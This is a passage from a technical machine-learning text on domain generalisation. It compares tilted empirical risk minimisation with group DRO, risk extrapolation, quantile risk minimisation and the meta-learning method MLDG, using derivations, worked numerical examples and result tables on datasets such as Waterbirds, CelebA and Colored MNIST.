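Positive tilting helped when the high losses came from a neglected group. In an experiment with vehicle data from 23 sensors, with each sensor treated as a group, a tilt of 0.1 raised the average accuracy on the worst tenth of the sensors from 42.1% to 70.7% and left the overall average at 85.3%. This is the closest of the paper's experiments to domain-level tilting, but it used the same sensors for training and testing.

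Simpler methods can sometimes do nearly as well as tilting. HIV-1 is a two-class dataset with four examples of the common class for every one of the rare class. On this dataset, a tilt of 50 raised accuracy on the rare class from 82.2% to 91.7% and lowered accuracy on the common class from 96.6% to 92.5%. Moving the decision threshold of the ERM classifier gave 91.6% on the rare class and 91.7% on the common class, each less than one point below the tilted result.

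Rare classes and wrong labels can occur in the same data, and two-level tilting can address them with tilts of opposite sign. Li, Beirami and colleagues removed examples from the rare class of HIV-1 until the class ratio was 1 to 20, then randomly reshuffled the labels of 30% of the examples. They used $t = 50$ between classes to give more weight to a neglected class, and $\tau = -2$ within each class to reduce the weight of mislabelled examples. The table gives the test accuracy of this method and several others. The robust risk and the focal loss both give more weight to high losses, GCE is a loss designed for wrong labels, and HAR is a regularisation method for data with both rare and mislabelled examples.

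| Method | Rare class, clean labels | Overall, clean labels | Rare class, 30% noise | Overall, 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.503 | 0.888 | 0.240 | 0.831 |
| Robust risk | 0.622 | 0.906 | 0.051 | 0.792 |
| Focal loss | 0.806 | 0.918 | 0.565 | 0.890 |
| GCE | 0.503 | 0.888 | 0.324 | 0.849 |
| HAR | 0.817 | 0.926 | 0.800 | 0.867 |
| Two-level TERM | 0.836 | 0.921 | 0.778 | 0.900 |

With noisy labels, two-level tilting raised accuracy on the rare class from 0.240 to 0.778. HAR, which Li, Beirami and colleagues added to the comparison in 2023, did slightly better on that class but worse overall. The robust risk treats every high loss as important, which can fail badly. It beat ERM on the rare class when the labels were clean, but with noise its accuracy there fell to 0.051.

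The two tilts solved the dilemma here because the experimenters knew that the errors affected individual labels and the neglect affected a whole class. Combining a positive tilt between domains with a negative one within them relies on a similar assumption, that a domain with a high loss is difficult and an isolated example with a high loss is wrong. This assumption fails if one domain is carelessly labelled throughout. The domains would then need a negative tilt, like the one used in another CIFAR-10 experiment, where 80 of 100 simulated annotators chose labels at random. Tilting the annotators' average losses with $t = -2$ gave an accuracy of 82.5%, about the same as removing the 80 by hand.

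Systematic errors are harder to handle. In a CIFAR-10 test, Li, Beirami and colleagues swapped 40% of the labels between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and kept only a tenth of the images in those classes. Two-level tilting correctly classified 58.5% of the test images in the affected classes, compared with 52.9% for ERM and 63.5% for HAR. Its accuracy on the unaffected classes was 91.3%, about three points below the other two methods.

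## Which new distributions tilting protects against

A positive tilt makes the training losses more even, but whether this helps on a new domain depends on how that domain relates to the sources. Two interpretations of the tilted objective make different assumptions about this relation. The first treats the objective as a worst case over reweighted versions of the training data, so it protects against targets that match one of those versions. The second treats it as a bound on the risk of a randomly drawn domain, which also covers domains unlike any of the sources, provided the sources and target come from the same distribution over domains.

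### The tilted loss as a penalised worst case

Imagine an opponent who decides how much each training example counts. The opponent chooses non-negative weights $q_1, \dots, q_n$ that sum to one, and wants the weighted loss to be as high as possible, but pays a price for departing from equal weights. The price depends on the KL divergence between $q$ and the uniform weights $u$, which are all $1/n$:

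$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \log\frac{q_i}{1/n} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \log(n q_i).$$

This is the average, under $q$, of the logarithm of each weight's ratio to $1/n$. It is zero when the weights are equal and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when one example has all the weight. For any $t > 0$, the tilted loss is exactly what the opponent can achieve at a price of $1/t$ per unit of divergence:

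$$\tilde R(t;\theta) = \max_{q}\Big\{\sum_i q_i\,\ell_i(\theta) - \frac{1}{t}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,u)\Big\}.$$

Li, Beirami and colleagues present this identity as a special case of the Donsker–Varadhan formula from probability theory, but a direct proof is short. The weights in the tilted gradient can be written as $w_i = e^{t(\ell_i - \tilde R)}/n$. Taking logarithms gives $\ell_i = \tilde R + \frac{1}{t}\log(n w_i)$. Substituting this for each loss turns the expression in braces into

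$$\tilde R + \frac{1}{t}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{w_i}{q_i} = \tilde R - \frac{1}{t}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,w).$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal. The opponent's best choice is therefore $q = w$, and the maximum is $\tilde R$. With a negative $t$, the sign of the last term flips, so $\tilde R$ becomes a minimum over $q$. A negative tilt optimises for a favourable reweighting of the data, in which the worst examples count for less.

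For losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 and $t = 2$, the opponent's best weights are 0.11, 0.21 and 0.68. The weighted loss is 0.875 and the KL divergence is 0.266. Subtracting the penalty, which is the KL divergence divided by $t$, gives $0.875 - 0.133 = 0.742$, the tilted loss. Equal weights would give 0.60. Putting all the weight on the highest loss would give only 0.55, because the penalty would then be $\frac{1}{2}\log 3 = 0.55$.

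Since no choice of $q$ can beat the maximum, every reweighting satisfies

$$\sum_i q_i\,\ell_i(\theta) \;\le\; \tilde R(t;\theta) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,u)}{t}.$$

Under the reweighting interpretation, tilting protects against all reweightings at once, but the bound gets looser as the weights move away from equal.

### A penalty is not a fixed radius

Li, Beirami and colleagues describe the weights as lying in a KL ball around the uniform distribution, but their formula contains a penalty. A ball would allow the opponent any weights with a divergence of at most $\rho$, free of charge, and no others. The two are related by

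$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(q\|u)\,\le\,\rho}\;\sum_i q_i\,\ell_i(\theta) = \min_{t>0}\Big\{\tilde R(t;\theta) + \frac{\rho}{t}\Big\}.$$

Fixing the radius makes the tilt depend on the losses and change as the model learns, while fixing the tilt makes the radius change instead. For the three example losses and $t = 2$, the opponent moves a distance of 0.266 from equal weights. Dividing all the losses by ten would reduce the distance to about 0.003, and multiplying them by ten would increase it to almost $\log 3 = 1.10$, with practically all the weight on the worst example. A fixed radius would give the same weights in all three cases.

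A developer who expects the proportions of the data to change by a certain amount should therefore fix the radius. The solution to the fixed-radius problem also minimises the tilted loss for some $t$, possibly infinite, but the developer does not know this $t$ in advance.

### Reweighted examples and mixtures of domains

Under sample-level tilting, the opponent can change how often each training example occurs but cannot add new ones. Suppose 85% of the cow images in the pooled sources show grass and 15% show sand. A target with the same images, but with 10% showing grass and 90% showing sand, has a KL divergence of 1.40 from the pooled data. With $t = 2$, its average loss is at most 0.70 above the tilted loss. If every source cow stood on grass, reweighting could not produce a cow on sand, and the bound would give no guarantee for a target that contained one.

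Under domain-level tilting, the opponent chooses weights for whole domains, so the reweighted data are a mixture of source domains. If the 85% above is the average of two equally large domains, with 90% and 80% of cows on grass, every mixture has between 80% and 90%, and none can match the target with 10%. Sample-level tilting covers far more distributions, but many of them are implausible, including one that consists mostly of mislabelled images.

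Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, describe worst-case training as a game with one round, in which the learner picks a predictor and the opponent then picks any mixture of the source domains. Since no mixture has a higher risk than the worst source domain, the opponent can simply choose that domain:

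$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\lambda}\,\sum_d \lambda_d R_d(\theta) = \min_\theta\,\max_d\,R_d(\theta).$$

Minimising the worst-case risk over all mixtures of the source domains is therefore the same as minimising the largest risk on any single source, as if the target were a copy of one of them. The KL penalty in domain-level tilting keeps the opponent from putting all its weight on one domain, so the solution lies between the one that minimises average risk and the one that minimises worst-domain risk. The penalty does not protect against any targets beyond these mixtures.

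Rosenfeld and colleagues consider this one-round game too pessimistic, since real test domains are not chosen to defeat the model. They study a repeated game in which the opponent presents one mixture after another and the learner can update the predictor after each. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight. For strongly convex losses, they prove that no method's worst-case regret grows more slowly with the number of rounds than that of ERM on the domains seen so far. This supports using ERM in systems that keep learning. It is less relevant to domain generalisation as usually tested, because there the learner gets only one attempt. Regret also adds up losses over rounds, which favours good average performance from the start.

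### Group DRO and the need for regularisation

The limit of domain-level tilting as $t \to \infty$ is a method in its own right, *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO). It minimises the highest average loss among a set of groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give an algorithm that maintains a weight $q_g$ for each group and repeats three operations:

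1. Choose a group $g$ at random, with equal probabilities, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on this example and $\eta_q$ is a step size, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
3. Take a gradient step on the example's loss, multiplied by $q_g$.

The weights $q_g$ depend on the whole history of losses, whereas tilted weights depend on the current losses. If the $m$ group losses stayed fixed, then after $T$ steps each $q_g$ would be roughly proportional to $e^{(\eta_q T/m)R_g}$, the domain-level weight for a tilt of $\eta_q T/m$. With three groups and $\eta_q = 0.01$, the effective tilt would be 2 after 600 steps and 10 after 3,000. It keeps growing until the group losses are equal or another group becomes the worst. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which switched to the worst group at every step, was unstable.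 Their algorithm converges at a rate of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ for convex losses and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

They tested it on three datasets in which a misleading cue usually predicts the label. Each group combines one label with one value of the cue. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. The task in CelebA is to predict the hair colour of celebrities, and blond men make up 1,387 of 162,770 training images. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

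| Dataset | Standard training: ERM | Standard training: group DRO | Strong $\ell_2$ penalty: ERM | Strong $\ell_2$ penalty: group DRO | Early stopping: ERM | Early stopping: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 21.3 | 84.6 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 37.8 | 86.7 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | – | – | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard training, both ERM and group DRO classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. As with tilting, the choice of objective hardly matters once every training loss is near zero. Group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA and gained less than a point on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO fails under these conditions, though it beat ERM by 17 points on Waterbirds.

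An $\ell_2$ penalty on the size of the parameters, thousands of times stronger than usual, prevents the network from fitting every training example. The objective then determines which examples it fits poorly. On Waterbirds, ERM with the strong penalty classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training examples correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Stopping training early had a similar effect. On MultiNLI, the stronger penalty did not help, but early stopping did. With early stopping, group DRO lowered average accuracy by between 0.6 and 2.8 points.

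Small groups remain a problem because the network overfits them more than large ones. In the Waterbirds model with a strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. One could add the same correction to the domain losses before tilting.

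Sampling every group equally often achieved much of the improvement on images alone. After a wider search over settings, the worst-group accuracies were as follows.

| Dataset | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Equal sampling accounted for more than 85% of the gain on the two image datasets, but it did worse than ERM on MultiNLI. A theoretical example from the same paper shows why fixed weights can be insufficient. If the losses are convex, some set of fixed weights always leads to the group DRO solution, but this need not be true for non-convex losses. Sagawa and colleagues construct two losses for which the lowest achievable maximum is 0.6, but any fixed weights lead to a solution with a maximum of 1.0. The maximum loss under tilting is at most $(\log 2)/t$ above the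 optimum, so any $t$ above 1.73 guarantees a maximum below 1.0 in this example.

These experiments are strong evidence for worst-group training when the test groups also occur in training, which is the case the mixture interpretation covers. The training set, like the test set, included waterbirds on land, though only a few, so the results do not show what happens on an unseen domain.

### Negative weights and risk extrapolation

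Risk extrapolation (REx), the method of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, reaches beyond mixtures by letting the opponent use negative weights. The weights still sum to one, but each may be as low as some $\lambda_{\min} < 0$. The opponent then gives the lowest allowed weight to every domain except the worst, which receives the rest:

$$\max_{\sum_d \lambda_d = 1,\;\lambda_d \ge \lambda_{\min}}\;\sum_d \lambda_d R_d = (1 - m\lambda_{\min})\max_d R_d + \lambda_{\min}\sum_d R_d.$$

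For domain risks of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 and $\lambda_{\min} = -1$, the weights are −1, −1 and 3, and the objective is 2.6, whereas a mixture of the domains cannot have a risk above 1.1. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that this game too reduces to a finite list, with one set of weights for each choice of worst domain. In their repeated game, however, generalising well over all such combinations is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

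Krueger and colleagues found a simpler version, V-REx, more stable and more effective. It adds a penalty on the variance of the domain risks:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{d=1}^{m} R_d(\theta) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big).$$

V-REx resembles domain-level tilting with a small $t$, which is approximately the average risk plus $t/2$ times the variance. Dividing the V-REx objective by $m$ gives the same expression when $\beta = mt/2$. The two methods differ more when $t$ and $\beta$ are larger, as can be seen from the weights on the three domains' gradients. The V-REx weights are divided by three so that each row sums to one.

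| Objective | Risk 0.2 | Risk 0.5 | Risk 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Domain-level tilt, $t = 2$ | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Worst domain | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| V-REx, $\beta = 6$ | −0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| REx, $\lambda_{\min} = -1$ | −1 | −1 | 3 |

Tilted weights are never negative, so tilting may neglect an easy domain but does not reward a higher loss there. REx can use negative weights, and in this example V-REx with $\beta$ above 3.75 pushes up the loss on the domain with the lowest risk. That can be useful if the model does well there by relying on a cue that is less reliable elsewhere. Once the risks are equal in all domains, every combination of them has the same risk, even with negative weights, so a larger shift in the same direction does no harm.

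Extrapolation helps on the target only if the target differs from the sources in the same directions as they differ from one another. In PACS, photographs, paintings and cartoons barely overlap, so a negative weight on photographs gives them a negative probability, and the result is not a valid distribution. For such domains, the argument for REx depends on the hope that a model with equal risks across the sources has learned something that also holds in other domains.

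Krueger and colleagues prove this under restrictive conditions. They assume that a system of linear equations links the inputs and the label, and that the domains include three different interventions on each input, each setting it to a different fixed value. A model with equal risks across these domains must then have learned the true causal coefficients. A wrong model has equal risks only at values that solve a quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions, so its risks can't be equal under all three interventions. With ten inputs this takes 30 interventions, far more than the three or four domains of a typical benchmark.

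The theorem also requires the label to be equally predictable in every domain. If a fifth of the cartoons had random labels, even a perfect model would have a higher risk on cartoons, and REx would increase the loss on the other domains to match. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that REx cannot distinguish noise from underfitting, and REx did poorly on their linear test problems with unequal noise. Tilting has a milder form of the same problem, since it gives extra weight to the noisy domain but never rewards a higher loss on the others.

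REx outperformed ERM on two simulated control tasks with misleading inputs, with results averaged over ten runs each. But when Krueger and colleagues tested V-REx on four ordinary benchmark datasets from DomainBed, the test suite of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, it scored within one percentage point of ERM on all four. On PACS, V-REx scored 85.8% and ERM 85.7%.

### A bound for randomly drawn domains

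The second interpretation of tilting doesn't restrict what the target contains. It assumes that the sources and the target are independent draws from the same distribution over domains, $\mu$. For a fixed model, the risk $R_D$ on a random domain $D$ is then a random number, and its *population tilted risk* is

$$\tilde R_\mu(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log \mathbb{E}_{D\sim\mu}\big[e^{tR_D}\big].$$

Markov's inequality states that a non-negative random variable $Z$ satisfies $\Pr[Z \ge a] \le \mathbb{E}[Z]/a$ for any $a > 0$. Let $Z = e^{tR_D}$ with $t > 0$, and let $a = \mathbb{E}[Z]/\delta$. Then

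$$\Pr\Big[e^{tR_D} \ge \tfrac{1}{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tR_D}\big]\Big] \le \delta.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_D \;\le\; \tilde R_\mu(t) + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{t}.$$

This could cover a target domain of sketches even if the source domains contain none, as long as $\mu$ can produce sketch domains. In exchange, the model may do arbitrarily badly on a share $\delta$ of domains.

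The developer knows only the source risks, and a natural step is to use their tilted average in place of $\tilde R_\mu(t)$. With risks of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 and $\delta = 0.1$, this gives

$$t = 2:\quad 0.742 + \frac{\log 10}{2} = 1.89, \qquad\qquad t = 10:\quad 0.990 + \frac{\log 10}{10} = 1.22.$$

The bound at $t = 10$ looks much better. Li, Beirami and colleagues derive a tighter inequality for non-negative losses, which lowers the first figure to 1.78 and leaves the second at 1.22.

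### Why three domains cannot support the lower figure

At a high tilt, the average of $e^{tR}$ depends almost entirely on the highest risks. With $t = 10$, the domain with a risk of 1.1 contributes about 60,000, which is more than 99% of the sum. A domain with a risk of 2 would contribute $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. If even one in a thousand domains had a risk of 2, the population average would be much higher than the sample average, and a sample of three would almost certainly include none of them.

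Suppose that 15% of all domains have a risk of 1.6 and the rest have risks of 0.2, 0.5 or 1.1, equally often. The chance that three source domains include none with a risk of 1.6 is $0.85^3$, or 61%. The developer could easily see risks of exactly 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 and conclude that a new domain's risk will be at most 1.22 with 90% probability, when it will actually exceed 1.22 with 15% probability. The bounds computed from the true distribution are 2.15 at $t = 2$ and 1.64 at $t = 10$, so the developer's estimates are too low by 0.26 and 0.42 respectively. The estimated bound of 1.89 at $t = 2$ still holds here because the added term $\log(1/\delta)/t$ is large enough to offset the error, but three domains do not guarantee that bound either.

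The problem gets worse if the developer picks the tilt that gives the lowest estimate. As $t$ grows, the estimate falls towards 1.1, the highest of the three source risks. The four domains are interchangeable draws, so for a model fixed in advance, the new domain has the highest risk with probability one in four, ignoring ties. Its risk is therefore no higher than the highest source risk with 75% probability, not the 90% that the estimate implies. Training on the source domains tends to lower this probability further, because it reduces their risks but not necessarily the new domain's.

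The estimate breaks down when there are at most $1/\delta$ source domains. The fixed-radius formula minimises $\tilde R(t) + \log(1/\delta)/t$ over $t$, which gives the worst-case risk over all domain weights within a KL divergence of $\log(1/\delta)$ from uniform. This quantity is known in finance as the entropic value-at-risk. For $\delta = 0.1$ the radius is 2.30, but weights on three domains can't be further than $\log 3 = 1.10$ from uniform. The worst case therefore puts all the weight on the domain with the highest risk, and the other two have no effect on the result. For this $\delta$, the same happens with any number of source domains up to ten.

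A higher tilt thus reduces the term that the developer can calculate, $\log(1/\delta)/t$, but increases the error in the term that the developer must estimate. The developer cannot determine the size of that error from the training data, because it depends on unseen domains.

### Minimising a quantile of the risk

If the aim is a low risk on most domains, a learner can try to minimise a quantile directly. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, also assume a distribution over domains and minimise the smallest number $r$ for which

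$$\Pr_{D\sim\mu}\big[R_D(\theta) \le r\big] \ge \alpha.$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$ this is the median risk, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the worst case, apart from domains of zero probability. They argue that average performance is too weak a goal and the worst case too conservative. They also argue that $\alpha$ has a clearer meaning than the settings of other methods. $\alpha$ is the share of domains on which the bound $r$ should hold, whereas the meaning of a tilt depends on the scale of the losses.

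The tail bound is an upper limit on the same quantile, where $\alpha = 1 - \delta$, and it can be loose. If the risks are normally distributed across domains with mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the population tilted risk is exactly $\bar r + t\sigma^2/2$, and the best choice of $t$ gives a bound of $\bar r + \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}$. For $\delta = 0.1$, this bound is $\bar r + 2.15\sigma$, while the true 90% quantile is $\bar r + 1.28\sigma$. With the usual estimates from the three example risks, $\bar r = 0.6$ and $\sigma = 0.458$, the bound is 1.58 and the quantile is 1.19.

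The quantile of the raw source risks is of little use because it can never exceed the highest of them. Empirical quantile risk minimisation (EQRM) therefore smooths the risks first. It places a bell curve at each source risk, adds the curves up to form a continuous distribution, and minimises the $\alpha$-quantile of that distribution. For the three example risks, a common rule sets the width of the curves to 0.39, and the quantile is then about 1.33 at $\alpha = 0.9$ and 1.83 at $\alpha = 0.99$. The quantile grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

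This lets EQRM account for risks higher than any observed in the source domains, which a tilted average of the source risks cannot do. But the upper tail depends on the shape and width of the bell curves, and Eastwood and colleagues say that each rule for choosing the width amounts to an assumption about how heavy the tail is. With three domains, that assumption largely determines the estimated tail.

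EQRM can also behave like REx. If it smooths the risks by fitting a single normal distribution to them, its objective is their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the domain with a risk of 0.2 has a gradient weight of about −0.23, so the method raises that domain's loss. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the standard deviation dominates the objective and the risks become equal. Eastwood and colleagues prove that this recovers the causal coefficients of a linear model under weaker conditions than Krueger and colleagues assume, but both proofs require the causal predictor to have the same risk in every domain.

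Their generalisation bound shows that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as both the number of domains and the number of examples per domain grow. It assumes that the domains come from a common distribution, but it allows any type of shift between them. The error in $\alpha$ depends on the number of domains, and Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is tight only when there are many. With few domains, a higher $\alpha$ still makes the method more cautious, but 90% no longer means that nine domains in ten will be within the limit. They report that EQRM nevertheless performs well with few domains, and that it outperformed leading methods on Colored MNIST and on datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, a collection of realistic distribution shifts. They also recommend comparing methods by the quantiles of their performance over test domains as well as by averages. That makes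 most sense for data with many domains, such as iWildCam, their main illustration, where each domain is a camera that photographs passing animals.

### The 2025 bounds concern negative tilt

The published version of *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed guarantees for tilting, but its main results are for negative tilts and do not apply to the positive tilts that protect against high-risk domains.

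The sign of the tilt $t$ matters because the losses are non-negative and may be unbounded. If $t$ is negative, $e^{t\ell}$ lies between 0 and 1, so its sample average converges quickly even if a few losses are very large. If $t$ is positive, those few losses dominate the average, as in the example with three domains, and the expected value of $e^{t\ell}$ may be infinite.

Aminian and colleagues assume that, for some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, the expected value of $\ell^{1+\varepsilon}$ is at most $\kappa^{1+\varepsilon}$ for every candidate predictor. They bound the gap between the tilted training loss and the expected loss on the same distribution by a term that shrinks as the number of examples $n$ grows, plus $|t|^\varepsilon\kappa^{1+\varepsilon}$. The second term shrinks only if the tilt $t$ approaches zero, so the tilt must do so for the whole bound to vanish. If $|t|$ is of order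 $n^{-1/(1+\varepsilon)}$, the gap shrinks at a rate of $n^{-\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$. When the losses have a finite second moment ($\varepsilon = 1$), $|t|$ and the gap are both of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the tilt for 10,000 examples would be around −0.01.

Another part of the theory covers distribution shift caused by noise or outliers in the training data, where the goal is good performance on clean data. In domain generalisation, by contrast, the target differs from all the sources, which may themselves be clean. Aminian and colleagues use their bounds to choose the tilt from the data in simple regression problems. A similar procedure for a positive tilt between domains would have to estimate the upper tail of the domain risks from the few source domains available.

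## The two methods on the same domains, separately and combined

MLDG's alignment reward depends on the gradients of the domain losses, and tilting depends on how high those losses are. The two can therefore respond quite differently to the same source domains, even in a model with one parameter.

### Two quadratic losses

Suppose the parameter is $\theta$ and the two source domains have the losses

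$$R_1(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2, \qquad R_2(\theta) = 2(\theta - 1)^2.$$

The first domain's loss is lowest at $\theta = 0$ and the second's at $\theta = 1$, and the second loss has four times the curvature. With equal weights, ERM solves $\theta + 4(\theta - 1) = 0$, which gives $\theta = 0.8$ and losses of 0.32 and 0.08.

For MLDG, take $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$. An inner step on the first domain moves $\theta$ to $0.9\theta$, and an inner step on the second moves it to $0.6\theta + 0.4$. Summed over both splits, the objective is

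$$\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 + 2(0.9\theta - 1)^2 \;+\; 2(\theta-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6\theta + 0.4)^2.$$

Its derivative is $8.6\theta - 7.36$, so the minimum is at $\theta \approx 0.856$. Domain-level tilting moves the minimum in the opposite direction, towards the point where the two losses are equal. They are equal when $\theta = 2(1 - \theta)$, which gives $\theta = 2/3$.

| Method | $\theta$ | Loss, domain 1 | Loss, domain 2 | Average loss | Product of gradients |
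|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.800 | 0.320 | 0.080 | 0.200 | −0.64 |
| MLDG, first-order | 0.826 | 0.341 | 0.060 | 0.201 | −0.57 |
| MLDG | 0.856 | 0.366 | 0.042 | 0.204 | −0.49 |
| Tilt, $t = 1$ | 0.768 | 0.295 | 0.107 | 0.201 | −0.71 |
| Tilt, $t = 10$ | 0.695 | 0.242 | 0.186 | 0.214 | −0.85 |
| Tilt, $t \to \infty$ | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 | −0.89 |

MLDG raises the worst-domain loss from 0.32 to 0.37, while tilting can lower it to 0.22. The product of the gradients is $4\theta(\theta - 1)$, which is negative between the two optima and lowest halfway between them. It is zero at either optimum, where one domain's gradient is zero. MLDG can therefore reduce the conflict by moving towards the nearer optimum. The ERM solution is already closer to the optimum of the second domain, whose loss is sharper, and MLDG moves further in that direction, which increases the first domain's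 loss. The first-order version moves just under half as far, as the algebra for small steps predicts.

The solution depends heavily on the size of the inner step. With $\alpha = 0.25$ it is 0.966. With $\alpha = 0.0005$, the value Li and colleagues used on PACS, it is 0.8002, almost the same as the ERM solution. A real network may have far larger curvatures than this example, so the second result is weak evidence about how the method behaves on PACS.

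The two methods can also move the solution in the same direction. Adding 0.5 to the second loss, as if that domain's labels had extra noise that no model could predict, leaves the gradients unchanged, so ERM and MLDG give the same answers as before. But the second domain now has the higher loss, so a very high tilt leads to $\theta = 1$, which moves the solution the same way as MLDG, but further.

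The example also doesn't show which method is better on a new domain. If the target is an unknown mixture of the two sources, the tilted solution is safer, since its loss can't exceed 0.22. If the target has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 1.1)^2$, whose optimum lies just beyond that of the second domain, MLDG does best, with a loss of 0.030, compared with 0.045 for ERM and 0.094 for the fully tilted solution.

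### Coloured digits

Colored MNIST comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which proposes a method for finding features for which the same classifier is best in every domain. In the version with two labels, the digit's shape gives the right label in 75% of images in every domain. Colour gives the right label in 90% of images in one source domain and 80% in the other, but in only 10% in the target. Simulating a shift by holding out either source domain therefore favours colour. A model that learned to follow colour in the other source domain is right on 80% or 90% of the held-out images, depending on which domain is held out, while a model that follows shape is right on 75%. More generally, the survey *Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that meta-learning makes a model robust only to the shift among the source domains, and the survey *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning*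 (2024) warns that it may miss causal relations unless the developer builds in suitable assumptions.

A model that uses colour alone shows what the alignment reward does here. Let $q$ be the probability that it gives to the label suggested by the colour. In a domain where colour is right with frequency $p$, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the log-odds of $q$ is $q - p$. The product of the two source gradients is therefore

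$$(q - 0.9)(q - 0.8).$$

When the domains are equally large, ERM gives $q = 0.85$, where the conflict between them is greatest. Relying less or more on colour reduces the conflict equally, so to first order the reward has no slope there, and MLDG with a small inner step stays at 0.85.

Domain-level tilting lowers the reliance on colour, but only to $q = 0.80$, the best value for the harder source domain, because every mixture of the sources has between 80% and 90% agreement between colour and label. When colour and shape suggest different labels, a model tuned to the 80% domain still follows colour, since it has odds of 4 to 1 for the colour's label and 3 to 1 for the shape's. Negative weights, as in REx, could describe a domain with 10% agreement, but the weights would have to be −7 on the 90% domain and 8 on the 80% domain.

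Sample-level tilting looks more promising, because the opponent can reweight individual images. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled source images and 10% of the target images. These are the same proportions as in the earlier example of cows on grass, so the KL divergence is again about 1.40, and the guarantee for reweighted examples applies to the target. It promises much less than it seems to, though. Suppose the model can choose its prediction freely for each combination of colour and shape, and let $p$ be the share of pooled images with a given combination for which one of the two labels is right. To minimise the tilted cross-entropy, the model gives that label a probability $q$ that satisfies

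$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/(1+t)}.$$

A positive tilt moves the predicted probabilities closer to 50%. Among pooled images whose colour and shape disagree, colour indicates the correct label 65% of the time. ERM gives the colour's label a probability of 65%, a tilt of 2 gives it 55%, and a tilt of 10 gives it 51%. The model still predicts the colour's label at every finite tilt, so accuracy in the target remains 10%.

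Tilting makes the errors less confident. The average loss in the target domain falls from 1.38 under ERM to 0.87 with $t = 2$, which is within the guaranteed upper bound of 1.24. However, a model that ignored the image and gave both labels equal probability would have a loss of 0.69, so the guarantee holds here even though the tilted model has a higher loss than uniform guessing.

These calculations establish what the objectives favour when the data are plentiful and the model is flexible, but not what a particular network will learn. In *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, Bae, Choi and Lee (2021) took the inner step on one source domain and measured the loss on the other. Their objective left out the meta-train loss, which MLDG includes. Without the extra penalty used in their full method, target accuracy averaged 64.2% over ten trials, compared with 13.6% when they took the step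 and measured the loss on the same domain. So cross-domain inner steps can reduce a network's reliance on colour, even though using colour lowers the held-out loss on every split.

Bae and colleagues explain this by comparing the inner step to fitting a classifier and the outer update to learning features that suit every domain. Their stopping rule may also have contributed, because it ends training when the validation losses on the source domains are similar enough, which favours models that do not rely on colour.

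A developer who chose models by source accuracy would have rejected this one, because its accuracy on images like those of the first source domain was 73.0%, against 89.3% for the version that relied on colour. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports a similar problem with a practical version of invariant risk minimisation on the same digits. Selecting by source performance would pick a model that did notably worse on the target than a predictor that ignores the input.

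### Where to put the tilt

MLDG and tilting are easy to combine, because one changes where the learner measures the losses and the other changes how it adds them up. The result depends on which losses the learner tilts. One option is to compute the whole MLDG objective for each split and tilt those totals. Another is to tilt only the held-out losses. With one domain held out at a time, $m$ source domains, and $F_d$ for the average loss on the domains other than $d$, the second option is

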